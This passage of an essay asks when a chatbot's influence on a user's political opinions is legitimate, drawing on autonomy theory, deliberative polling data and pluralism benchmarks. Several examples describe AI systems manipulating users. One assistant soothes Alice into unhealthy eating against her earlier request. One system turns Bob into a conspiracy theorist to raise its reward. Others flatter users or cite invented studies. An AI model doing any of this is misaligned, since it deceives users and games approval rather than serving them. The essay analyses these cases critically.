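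Christman's condition concerns how a person relates to an attitude, given its history, and does not require them to approve of that history. He says that someone might think their upbringing too restrictive and still accept the character it gave them. Likewise, the user who learns that the study was invented and still wants the reform passes his test. That seems right about whether the opinion is now the user's own, but the conversation was still dishonest. A procedural standard must therefore add to Christman's condition a requirement about what the user thinks of the process.

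Another difference between opinions and cravings is that an addict can disown a craving and go on having it, whereas someone who concludes that they have no grounds for an opinion has a reason to think it may be false, and will often start to give it up. Learning how an opinion arose can therefore show someone that they lack evidence they thought they had, as well as make them feel alienated from it.

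### How manipulation can produce its own approval

The main difficulty with endorsement arises in four steps:

1. When users judge a conversation, they rely on the beliefs, values and trust that they have at that moment.
2. The conversation may have changed those beliefs, values and trust.
3. If it changed them in its own favour, users will approve of it whether or not it deserves approval.
4. Their approval therefore cannot, by itself, distinguish a fair conversation from successful manipulation.

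In the agreeable conversation, for example, the chatbot praises the user's thinking. When the user is later asked whether they thought the matter through, they say yes, partly because the chatbot told them they had.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and endorses the assistant's influence, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

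People can also do this to each other without AI. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes a woman whose upbringing taught her that women ought to be subordinate to men. When she reflects on her life, she approves of it and of her submissiveness. We could ask whether she also approves of the values behind that approval, but those came from the same upbringing, and any higher ones may have too. Philosophers call this the *regress* problem because each approval needs another to support it.

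One way out, which some philosophers favour, is to require that autonomous people not only reflect on their desires but also form them free of constraint by others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this threatens the neutrality that made the idea attractive, because someone who freely chooses to live under another's authority would then not count as autonomous. Christman instead excludes reflection under conditions that guarantee a particular result, such as drugs that prevent concentration, intimidation, or an education that leaves little room for questions. These conditions are easy to recognise, but it is much harder to say whether ten minutes of flattery belongs on the list. Including it assumes that flattery distorts people's judgement, which is part of what their endorsement was supposed to reveal.

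### Williams's critical theory principle

Bernard Williams addressed a similar problem in politics. He thought that a legitimate state must offer its subjects a justification of its power that they can accept. But a state could use the media it owns to brainwash its subjects into accepting anything. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) explains his answer, the *critical theory principle*. Under this principle, a state cannot count its subjects' agreement in its favour if its own coercive power produced that agreement, because the justification would then be circular.

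Williams argues in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002) that if people learn they accept a moral claim solely because somebody's power made them accept it, they have no reason to go on accepting it. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes the test as whether subjects would still accept the state's authority if they were not subject to force.

Aytac argues that the principle rules out too much. Some people accept a state's justification because the state's power over *other* people is an important part of their own social identity. The principle discounts their acceptance because the state's power produced it, even though the state has not coerced or dominated them.

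A chatbot that can only write text usually has no coercive power, so the principle does not apply to it directly. Its point about circularity does, because approval that a conversation produced cannot show that the conversation was legitimate. Taken literally, though, this would condemn good teaching, since a statistics course changes how students judge evidence and therefore how they judge the course. The word "solely" in Williams's 2002 version helps avoid this problem, because the students can also point to proofs and data that anyone can check. A user whose only reason for supporting the reform is an invented study has no such evidence.

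The same point can be put in terms of probability. Let A mean that a user approves of a conversation afterwards. Approval is evidence of legitimacy only if it is more likely after legitimate conversations than after manipulative ones, that is, if

P(A | legitimate) / P(A | manipulative) > 1.

If 90% of users approve after a balanced conversation and 90% after a flattering one, the ratio is 1 and their approval is no evidence of which kind they had. If 85% approve after a balanced conversation and 95% after a flattering one, the ratio is about 0.9, and approval is weak evidence of flattery. These figures are invented, but the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give some reason to expect a ratio near 1 for false claims, because participants had little sense of which partners were making them.

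### Approval under better conditions

People who want to keep endorsement as a standard can ask for it under conditions that make it more informative. Each condition below helps in some cases and fails in others.

**Approval beforehand.** A user could agree to an influence before it affects their judgement. This would rule out what happened to Alice. But people can agree to things that turn out badly for them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which an assistant helps a man achieve his greatest ambition, to be a poet, and keeps encouraging him even though he then hates the life. Requiring approval of the result would also exclude too much, because nobody can approve in advance of a conclusion they will reach through an argument they have not heard. It works better if users approve only of the method, for instance by asking for the best arguments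 on both sides. They would still need to know what the method involves, and few people would think to specify that any studies cited must be real.

One way to apply Christman's condition is to tell users afterwards what the chatbot invented, what it left out, who paid for it and what it would have written if they had leaned towards the opposite view. Users of the chatbot that invented some of its claims, the agreeable one and the sponsored one could then object to what they could not see before. Disclosure helps less when a user's values have changed, because someone whom a system has turned into a conspiracy theorist may learn exactly how it happened and be grateful.

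Disclosure can also make people reject sound changes of mind. Christman discusses a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she concludes that she is more committed than ever, the announcement may shake the relationship. Users may likewise doubt a well-supported opinion simply because somebody has made its origins sound sinister. Whoever writes the disclosure also influences users by choosing what to include.

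An experiment could allow for some of this by randomly assigning people to a balanced or a manipulative conversation. Researchers would ask separately about the opinion, the reasons and the process, then disclose how the chatbot worked and ask again. Another group would have a balanced conversation, then read a description of it as ominous as the one given for the manipulative chatbot. If that group withdrew its approval as often as the people who had been manipulated, the loss of approval would reflect suspicion raised by the disclosure. If 80% still approved of the balanced conversation and only 20% of the manipulative one, the ratio above would be 4, and approval after disclosure would be useful evidence. Asking people only whether a conversation changed their mind, or whether they enjoyed it, would not show whether they endorse the change.

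**Approval by a self not yet influenced.** This test resembles Newey's version of Williams's test. One imagines the user as they would be without the conversation and asks how that person would judge it. That person could object to Alice's assistant. But a user who had never heard of ballots dropping out might also reject a concern about them that the balanced conversation would have taught them to understand. The test is also too lenient towards influences that flatter what the user already thinks. Someone who leans towards the reform may be happy for a chatbot to tell them they are right, both before and after the agreeable conversation.

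One test of endorsement is whether the user still holds the new opinion after hearing the best case against it. Researchers can run this test without imagining what a different version of the user would think, and it directly addresses the problem of one-sided conversations. It does not reliably expose an invented study, since opponents may not know that the study is invented. It also fails if the chatbot has taught the user to distrust everyone who disagrees. The test can reject sound opinions too, because an opponent as skilled as the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested may talk people out of them. An opinion that survives such an opponent may be no better supported than one that does not, since the user may only hold it more stubbornly.

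### When the earlier and the later self disagree

All these conditions assume that it is clear whose approval counts. If a user's earlier self disapproves of a change and their later self approves of it, a rule that consults only the earlier self will reject the same change that a rule consulting only the later self will accept.

Take Ruth, a voter who starts out opposed to ranked-choice voting because she wants a quick, simple count. After talking to a chatbot, she cares more about the freedom to back a minor candidate and supports the reform. Both selves agree on the facts, including that the reform costs one unit of simplicity and adds one unit of freedom. The earlier Ruth gives simplicity a weight of 0.7 and freedom a weight of 0.3, and the later Ruth reverses these weights. If each self judges the change by how good she thinks the reform is, the results are:

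- Earlier Ruth: 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so V(earlier, c) = −1
- Later Ruth: 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4, so V(later, c) = +1.

More disclosure would not settle this, because neither Ruth is missing any facts. Averaging the two scores gives zero and, worse, favors stronger influence. If the chatbot had pushed the later Ruth's weight on freedom to 0.9, her score would have been +0.8 and the average +0.2, so the more extreme conversation would pass even though the milder one did not. We also cannot use endorsement to decide which Ruth should judge, since each may reasonably prefer her own values to the other's.

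The earlier and later Ruth may disagree less if they judge the process separately from the outcome. The earlier Ruth could consistently call the conversation fair and still regret where it led. V(earlier, process) and V(later, process) would then both be +1, even though the two selves would vote differently. This supports a procedural standard, but not in every case, because a conversation that taught Ruth to dismiss all electoral research would also have changed her view of what a fair conversation looks like.

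Philosophers discuss this problem in the context of large decisions. *Choosing for changing selves I* gives the example of someone deciding whether to become a parent who expects that having a child would change their values. They could decide by their present values or by the ones they would have later, and the two may lead to different decisions.

Carroll and colleagues analyze how the choice of judge affects an AI system. In their model, a person has a *cognitive state* θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and a reward function R_θ that scores the system's actions as the person in that state would judge them. The system's actions can change θ. If no policy is best under the reward functions of all the states the person could reach, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*.

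Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer could give an AI system. Their main example is Bob, whom a system can expose to conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes in conspiracies, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step breaks even after two exposures and is 100 ahead after three, so with enough time it will always turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

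| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | The starting values can become locked in, or the person can end up miserable, as the poet does |
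| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, if the AI leaves the person's development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Quick gains such as clickbait still pay |
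| Privileged reward | One self chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Doing nothing may be the only option |

The last objective depends on what Carroll and colleagues call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π meets this condition if its expected utility, evaluated from every reachable state θ, is at least that of a system that does nothing: EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for all θ. Among the policies that pass, the objective selects one for which no passing alternative is better for some selves without being worse for others. Ruth's change fails because the earlier Ruth would prefer no conversation, and many changes that people are later glad of would fail too.

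Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. Developers already face this choice when they train chatbots. In a common training method, people pick which of several finished answers they prefer. Carroll and colleagues think this resembles final reward, because people judge an answer after it has influenced them. Unless developers take special measures, such training may reward chatbots for flattering people or hiding information.

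The small, invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real users. The model also assumes that everyone's reward functions are known. Endorsing a change of mind involves judging a change from one set of values to another, but these functions score the system's actions and cannot directly score such a change. Carroll and colleagues recognise this limit but remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

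If we keep all of Bob's numbers in their model but replace the conspiracy theories with something worthwhile, the same influence may look desirable. For example, a child who hates reading may come to love it after lessons. The child's earlier and later selves disagree just as Bob's do, but few people would object to the lessons. A table of each self's verdicts therefore cannot show which self to believe. *Disputing Autonomy* criticises theories like Frankfurt's and Christman's for treating autonomy as a metaphysical matter, when in practice people claim it, dispute it and settle the dispute. On that view, Ruth's "I stand by it" is a claim that others can challenge by pointing to something in the conversation.

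### Control while the change is under way

Nora Ammann's series of posts *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Of the objectives above, initial reward most clearly risks preventing legitimate changes, because it can hold people to the values they started with. For Ammann, legitimacy depends on how the change happened. In one of her examples, a man falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and comes to love the music. In another, a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make a woman love jazz. Both people presumably endorse their new taste.

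For Ammann, the difference depends on how much each person determined the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. This criterion does not require choosing between the earlier and the later self, because it looks at what the person could do in between. She offers it as a starting point and describes a case it does not settle, in which a recommendation algorithm feeds someone videos until they are obsessed with jazz. Being able to stop may not always be necessary, since people sometimes have good reasons to commit to something they cannot leave halfway.

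All five users in the ranked-choice case could have closed the window at any moment, so being able to stop does not distinguish their conversations. Users also need a reason to stop or redirect a conversation. The user of the balanced chatbot heard about the harder ballot and the slower count and could ask more about either. The user whose chatbot invented some of its claims could have asked for the source of the turnout figures, but had no particular reason to doubt them.

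## How deliberative forums change opinions

Deliberative forums are meetings organised for ordinary citizens to discuss a public question. Someone who hears only one side of an issue has little reason to ask about the other, so good organisers make sure that everyone hears objections to what they already think. Political theorists have worked out in some detail when such a discussion changes minds legitimately, and researchers have run many forums and measured how opinions changed.

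### Why a procedure could make a change legitimate

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a person speaking in earnest claims three things at once: that the statement is true, that it is right by norms the listener could accept, and that the speaker means it. The listener may challenge any of these claims. If a neighbour says "You should vote yes, because ranked-choice voting is fairer", the listener can ask whether she has described the count correctly, whether her idea of fairness is a good one, and whether she believes what she is saying. She can defend the first two claims with arguments, but she can show her sincerity only by how she behaves over time.

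Habermas contrasts this way of talking with strategic action, in which the speaker uses words to get a result. Much of what other philosophers call manipulation is strategic action that the speaker conceals.

Habermas thinks people should settle disputes about whether a claim is true or right through *discourse*, a discussion in which anyone able to contribute may take part, question any claim and introduce new ones, and nobody may use threats or status to stop them. Only the "unforced force of the better argument" should change people's minds. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) describes Habermas's ideal speech situation as a thought experiment in which people make and counter every argument and weigh them all without coercion. The paper places real discussions on a scale below this ideal, with most everyday conversations near the bottom.

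Joshua Cohen, an American political philosopher, applied a similar ideal to political decisions in 1989. *Thinking through Democracy* quotes his phrase for it, "free and public reasoning among equals". His ideal procedure has four features:

- the participants are free, in that only the results of their deliberation and its preconditions bind them
- they give reasons for proposals, and those reasons decide what happens
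- they are equal, both in the formal rules and in that wealth and power outside the room do not affect their chance to contribute
- they look for reasons that everyone could accept, and vote if they cannot agree.

Joshua Cohen holds that a decision is legitimate if free and equal people could agree to it by reasoning in this way. Someone who loses a fair discussion still disagrees, but nobody has ignored or tricked them. Other theorists, such as Hélène Landemore, defend deliberation by arguing that it tends to produce better answers.

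Luskin and colleagues offer a defence that concerns individual opinions. They suppose that everyone has a *full-consideration attitude* A\*, the opinion they would hold with unlimited information and thought, which fits their own values and interests best. If A is a person's present opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, its appropriateness for that person is

α = 1 − |A − A\*|.

A voter at 0.5 who would be at 0.8 after full consideration has an α of 0.7, and a discussion that moves her to 0.7 raises it to 0.9. But nobody can observe A\*, so researchers cannot check directly whether a forum has brought people closer to it. They have to argue from the quality of the procedure, and real procedures meet the ideals only in part. Neither Habermas nor Joshua Cohen says how closely a procedure must meet those ideals to be good enough.

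### The steps of a deliberative poll

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll in the 1980s. It responds to a problem that economists call *rational ignorance*. One vote among millions almost never decides anything, so most people have little reason to study complicated policies. In a meeting of a few hundred, each person's opinion counts for more, and organisers can make the studying easier. A full deliberative poll works as follows:

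1. Organisers draw a random sample of the relevant public and survey its opinions.
2. Participants receive briefing materials with the arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members disagree with each other has already checked these for accuracy and balance.
3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend, and organisers assign them at random to small groups.
4. Moderators take each group through the competing arguments and ask for others, without hinting at their own views.
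5. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who hold opposing views.
6. Participants answer the original survey again in confidence, with added questions about the event.

Where possible, a control group answers both surveys without receiving the briefing or attending.

Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies usually end with a joint recommendation, but a deliberative poll has no vote and does not seek consensus, so it departs from Joshua Cohen's ideal of deliberation. This helps researchers study opinion change because participants never have to tell the group their final opinions, which should reduce the pressure to agree, and researchers can follow each person's opinion separately.

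In his 2009 book *When the People Speak*, Fishkin judges the quality of deliberation by five criteria. Each depends on particular steps of the poll.

| Criterion | What it requires | Steps that serve it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Participants have reasonably accurate information that bears on the issue | Vetted briefing, expert panels |
| Substantive balance | People with other views answer the arguments that one side offers | Arguments for and against, moderated groups, opposing experts |
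| Diversity | The participants hold the main positions found among the public | Random sample, random assignment to groups |
| Conscientiousness | Participants sincerely weigh the merits of the arguments | Small groups, preparing questions, confidential survey |
| Equal consideration | Participants judge an argument on its merits, whoever offers it | Trained moderators, confidential survey |

Organisers can check the briefing and the make-up of the sample before the discussion starts. They have much less control over conscientiousness and equal consideration, which depend on how participants listen and think. The design relies partly on a finding by the psychologist Ziva Kunda that people try harder to be accurate when they expect to have to justify their judgements to others.

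None of the criteria requires speakers to be sincere, although Habermas does. An expert could argue well for a policy she privately opposes without violating any of them. This is acceptable in the poll because another expert is there to answer her.

### America in One Room

The best-known deliberative poll took place in Dallas in September 2019. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 526 registered voters from across the United States who took part and a control group of 844. The participants discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in groups of about 13. Before and after the discussions, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

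The researchers classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised. On these, at least 15% of each party had chosen the strongest possible position, at opposite ends of the scale, and most members of each party who had a view leaned towards their own party's end. The table gives average ratings for six of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
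|---|---|---|---|
| Resettle fewer refugees | 3.30, 2.39 | 7.05, 4.72 | 3.75, 2.33 |
| Keep protections for people brought to the country illegally as children | 8.74, 9.25 | 4.64, 6.11 | 4.10, 3.14 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16, 8.56 | 4.24, 6.15 | 2.92, 2.41 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31, 6.34 | 3.26, 2.57 | 5.05, 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82, 3.51 | 2.68, 1.35 | 4.14, 2.16 |
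| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1, 7.94 | 3.5, 2.96 | 4.59, 4.98 |

The parties moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. On 20, either the narrowing was significant compared with the control group or the parties ended up on the same side. Not everyone moved to the middle. Both parties became more favourable to the trade agreement, for example, with Republicans moving from opposition to support. Republicans moved a long way on immigration, and Democrats became much less enthusiastic about expensive economic programmes.

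The average gap between the parties across the 26 proposals fell by about 0.9 points. The parties had started closer together on the other 21 proposals, and they moved significantly closer on only five of those. Hewitt and colleagues, who later used four of Fishkin's polls as a benchmark for chatbots, found an average fall of 0.31 points across a different set of proposals.

Partisans who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the other party's strongest partisans on all 26 proposals. Some movement would be expected even without deliberation, because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, and some would give a milder answer in a second survey. The effect remained significant on every proposal after comparison with the control group, which allows for this.

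Participants also came to like members of the other party more. On a feeling thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' average rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings barely changed.

Most of the changes in policy opinion did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a single score from liberal to conservative. Ten months later, the participants' scores had moved most of the way back, and the long-term effect appeared to vanish in comparison with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a poll aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is a reasonable defence of the poll as advice to governments, but it is less helpful for deciding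 which opinion is really a participant's own, since people may revert because they have forgotten good reasons or because they have since heard better ones. The effects of one-sided persuasion in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments also faded, so fading does not distinguish it from deliberation.

Voting intentions showed a larger difference. A year after the weekend, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 3.8 percentage points in the control group and by 28.2 points among the participants. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to a "civic awakening": participants followed the campaign more closely, knew more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. But in their analysis, opinion changes during the weekend account for only about a two-point increase in the probability of voting for Biden, and those three factors had no significant effect on intending to vote for him, so most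 of the difference remains unexplained. People willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may also differ from people who only answer surveys, although the two groups began with similar political knowledge and similar views of those who disagreed with them.

### Which step changes minds

A deliberative poll combines reading, talking, listening to experts and spending a weekend with strangers. If reading alone caused the changes in opinion, organisers could get the same result by sending everyone the briefing, without bringing them together.

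In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer examined an Australian citizens' jury. According to Participedia, the jury met for four days to consider the future of the Bloomfield Track, a controversial road through a rainforest in Far North Queensland. The jurors' attitudes changed more during the information phase than during the formal discussion that followed. Goodin and Niemeyer conclude that much deliberation happens "within", as people think the matter over for themselves.

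The case provides only limited evidence about discussion, for two reasons. Citizens' juries are small, with at most about two dozen members. The jurors also received the information first, when they had the most left to learn, and discussion might have changed their minds just as much if it had come first.

*Disaggregating deliberation's effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment in New Haven, Connecticut, using a deliberative poll on expanding the local airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed revenue-sharing first. After the first session, the half that had not yet discussed a topic could serve as a control group for the half that had, because everyone had received the same invitation and briefing. Discussion had only a slight effect on opinions about the airport, which people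 already knew and cared about, and a much larger effect on opinions about revenue-sharing, which few had thought about. The experiment was small, with 133 participants according to J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*.

Fishkin and colleagues read this and a later experiment as showing that information alone produces little or no opinion change. This seems to contradict Goodin and Niemeyer, but people received information differently in the two settings. Jurors normally hear and question witnesses in person, whereas poll participants receive a document they may not read carefully. Both results fit the idea that people change their minds when something makes them think about the information, such as questioning a witness or preparing for a group discussion. They also suggest that any procedure will move opinions less on issues people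 have already argued about for years.

### Domination by the advantaged

Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young objected in the 1990s and 2000s that deliberation is less neutral than it looks. As Scudder (2015) summarises them, a forum that accepts only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes those who make their case through emotional speech or rhetoric. For example, a confident lawyer will sound more reasonable than a nervous cleaner even when the cleaner knows more about the issue, so the lawyer's education partly sways the group.

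Luskin and colleagues tested whether this happens, using 21 deliberative polls. They took each small group's average opinion on each issue, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. They then compared the group's average before the discussion, A₁, with its average afterwards, A₂:

D = (A₂ − A₁) × R,

where R is +1 if the group's advantaged members started above the group average and −1 if they started below it. A positive D means that the group moved towards the advantaged members' starting position. For example, if a group starts at 0.6 and its men average 0.8, a move to 0.65 gives D = +0.05, and a move to 0.55 gives −0.05.

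Groups moved towards the views of their male, better-educated or better-off members in fewer than half of the cases, between 44.7% and 48.5% depending on the definition of advantage. The average movement was tiny by every definition. If advantaged members usually won the others over, these figures would have been clearly higher.

The result answers only part of the objection, because it measures how opinions moved and not how people treated each other. A group could interrupt its female members throughout the weekend and still move away from the men's original view. Young also wanted forums to accept other kinds of speech, such as personal stories. America in One Room did this to some extent, because many participants talked about relatives and acquaintances who were in the country illegally. Those immigrants could not speak for themselves, because the sample included only registered voters.

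### Group polarisation

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. He calls this the *law of group polarization* and gives two causes. If most members favour a proposal, most of the arguments they hear will favour it too. Members also compare themselves with each other and shift their opinions to keep the group's approval.

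Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll weakens both causes of polarisation. The briefing and the moderators supply arguments the group lacks, and the confidential survey means nobody has to take a public position. Luskin and colleagues found slightly more moderation than polarisation in the 21 polls, with groups moving towards the nearer end of the scale in 45.4% of cases. Opinions within a group became more alike in 59.5% of cases, but usually by very little.

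Luskin and colleagues infer that participants were mostly weighing the merits. The figures don't establish this, because opinions drifting at random would also move towards the nearer extreme about half the time. But they are evidence against strong and regular social pressure.

Much of this evidence also comes from people with a stake in the method. Fishkin is an author of every deliberative polling study described here, and Democracy Journal describes the method as "more or less owned and operated" by him. But other researchers have also found patterns that do not fit Sunstein's law. In *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019) analysed a large experiment in which organisers randomly assigned people to groups discussing American fiscal policy. Sunstein could accept all these results, since his argument applies most clearly to like-minded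 people talking without a moderator.

### Why anyone else should accept the result

The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to giving forums authority over people who did not attend. Randomly selected participants resemble the public when they arrive, but the forum is meant to change their opinions, so they may no longer resemble the public afterwards. If a government acts on their conclusions, it asks citizens who have not heard the arguments to defer blindly, which Lafont thinks is incompatible with self-government.

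The better answer to this objection is to treat the forum's result as advice. Fishkin and colleagues describe the participants' considered judgements as a recommendation, and Lafont herself welcomes forums that give the public new arguments to examine. Another answer is that voters already defer to others, such as politicians and newspapers, and that a random sample has fewer interests of its own. This answer is weaker because voters can remove politicians and choose their newspapers.

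Her objection does not apply to the participants' own changes of mind. Someone who came to support the trade agreement during the weekend in Dallas can give the reasons that persuaded them, while someone steered to the same opinion because the Dallas participants reached it may have no such reasons.

### Who writes the briefing

In every forum, someone decides what the participants read and whom they hear. In 2016 the government of South Australia convened a citizens' jury on whether the state should store nuclear waste from other countries. *Testimonies of bias by members of the 2016 SA Nuclear Waste Jury* (2018), a post on the blog Equality by Lot, collects jurors' complaints that the process favoured the plan. One juror learned a great deal about the nuclear fuel cycle but came away deeply distrustful of the industry, because the harder its supporters pushed, the more suspicious the jury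 became. The article the post draws on concludes that bias is inevitable when the government that pays for a jury also strongly promotes one answer.

These accounts come from jurors who were unhappy with the process, so they cannot establish how biased the materials were. They do suggest that participants sometimes notice a slant and react against it, although jurors who never learned that an argument was missing could not have complained about its omission.

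Deliberative polls address the problem by having opponents check the same text. For America in One Room, experts with opposing perspectives and a non-partisan advisory committee vetted the briefing. More than 90% of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. These safeguards don't rule out bias that all the checkers share. Opponents are good at spotting a weak version of their own case, but they may all overlook a position that none of them holds. The proposals in Dallas came from presidential candidates and other policymakers, so a policy that no prominent politician was discussing was unlikely to appear in the briefing.

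## Access to representative viewpoints

People cannot weigh a consideration they have not encountered. The user of the one-sided chatbot never learned that some ballots drop out of the count, so that fact could not affect their decision. A user can at least question a weak argument, but nothing in the conversation reveals that an argument is missing.

Leaving out viewpoints matters most when the chatbot is the user's only source. In a referendum on electoral reform, someone who reads a leaflet from the yes campaign will probably see one from the no campaign too, but someone who asks a chatbot to explain the proposal may look no further. Still, no answer can include everything people have said about an electoral system. The chatbot has to select viewpoints, and people disagree about what the selection should represent.

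### Representative of what

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes two ways a language model could handle disagreement. A model is *distributionally pluralistic* if its answers match the distribution of opinion in some population. It is *Overton-pluralistic* if it gives the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model could also select viewpoints according to the weight of the evidence or, where few people can assess the evidence themselves, according to expert opinion.

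Distributional pluralism is defined across many answers. If 60% of the public held a view, a model could meet the definition by giving only that view to 60 of every 100 users. This makes the definition useless as a standard of access, since a user could still see just one view. The example below therefore applies the proportions within a single answer.

Suppose a chatbot has 30 sentences to discuss how the user's state should elect its legislature. Some people want to keep the present system, some want ranked-choice voting, and some want proportional representation, which gives parties seats in proportion to their votes. All the figures in this example are invented.

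| Position | Public | Experts | Sentences by public opinion | Sentences in equal shares | Sentences by expert opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present system | 60% | 20% | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| Ranked-choice voting | 30% | 70% | 9 | 10 | 21 |
| Proportional representation | 10% | 10% | 3 | 10 | 3 |

**Public opinion (18/9/3).** Dividing the sentences by public opinion gives most users more of what they already think. Three sentences are hardly enough to explain how proportional representation works and why anyone wants it. A position held by 1% of the public would get a third of a sentence, so in practice it would be left out, yet many opinions that are now common once had as little support. Popularity is also poor evidence that a position is right. Participants in the Dallas deliberative poll changed their minds on many proposals after studying them, so a survey of people who have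 not studied a question is a doubtful guide to what they should hear about it. And if chatbots change people's opinions, later surveys will partly measure the chatbots' influence.

**Equal shares (10/10/10).** Overton pluralism only requires an answer to include every reasonable position, but equal space is the simplest way to do that. The danger is *false balance*. A user who sees three cases of equal length may conclude that experts are evenly divided, although 70% of them favour ranked-choice voting. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this "both-sidesism" and warn that it can mislead users about how credible each view is. Equal shares also depend on how the chatbot counts positions. If it splits supporters of the present system into those who like its simplicity and those who distrust any change to the count, there are four positions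 with 7.5 sentences each, and the case for the present system grows from 10 sentences to 15.

**Expert opinion (6/21/3).** Experts know more than most voters about how often ballots drop out and how long a count takes, but they have no special authority on how much a simple count matters compared with the freedom to back a minor candidate. This division gives a fifth of the answer to the view most of the public holds, and voters who hold it could reasonably suspect the chatbot of campaigning. The minority position again gets only three sentences.

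A chatbot can avoid some of these faults by not using length to show how much support a position has. It could give each position enough space for its best case, say in one sentence how the public and experts divide, and follow the evidence on factual points such as the length of the count. It would still have to decide which positions are reasonable. The *Roadmap* counts an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it. A refuted claim can therefore qualify if enough people believe it. The definition combines two of the standards in the table, and a developer who applies it literally will sometimes produce false balance.

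### How a chatbot comes to select what it presents

The organisers of a forum finalise the briefing in advance, so critics can read it and object. A chatbot writes a new answer for each user, usually without anyone checking it first. The way the user phrases the question partly determines what the answer includes.

In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI tested its models for political bias with about 500 questions. It wrote five versions of a question on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The neutral question about the American border with Mexico, for example, asked what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the charged conservative version said that the country was being invaded. OpenAI reported that its models stayed close to objective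 on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, and that charged liberal wording had the largest effect.

A user can also affect which viewpoints a model presents just by revealing an opinion. In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) split people's free-form responses to subjective questions into separate claims and checked how many of those claims models covered. Coverage fell when the researchers told a model what the user believed, as it does in the agreeable ranked-choice conversation.

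A model's training text can also affect which viewpoints it presents. Zaghouani (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, argues that English-language sources dominate this text and bring their own political concepts. He cites fieldwork in Senegal, where Wolof speakers use the word *demokaraasi* to stress collective security and solidarity more than individual choice among candidates. A model that treats the word as a plain translation of "democracy" may omit this view of what elections are for. Zaghouani's evidence consists of examples and earlier studies, so it doesn't show how often such omissions happen.

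Developers then adjust the model through further training and standing instructions. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has rewarded it for answering in ways that don't identify it as conservative or liberal. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company also wants Claude to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, so someone at the company has to judge where consensus exists. Businesses that build products on Claude do not have to follow these standards, so two chatbots that run on the same model may present different viewpoints.

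### Whether people find their own view in an answer

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how much of the range of opinion a model's answer covers. For a question x, let W(x) be the set of reasonable viewpoints. Then

coverage = (viewpoints in W(x) that the answer represents) / (all viewpoints in W(x)).

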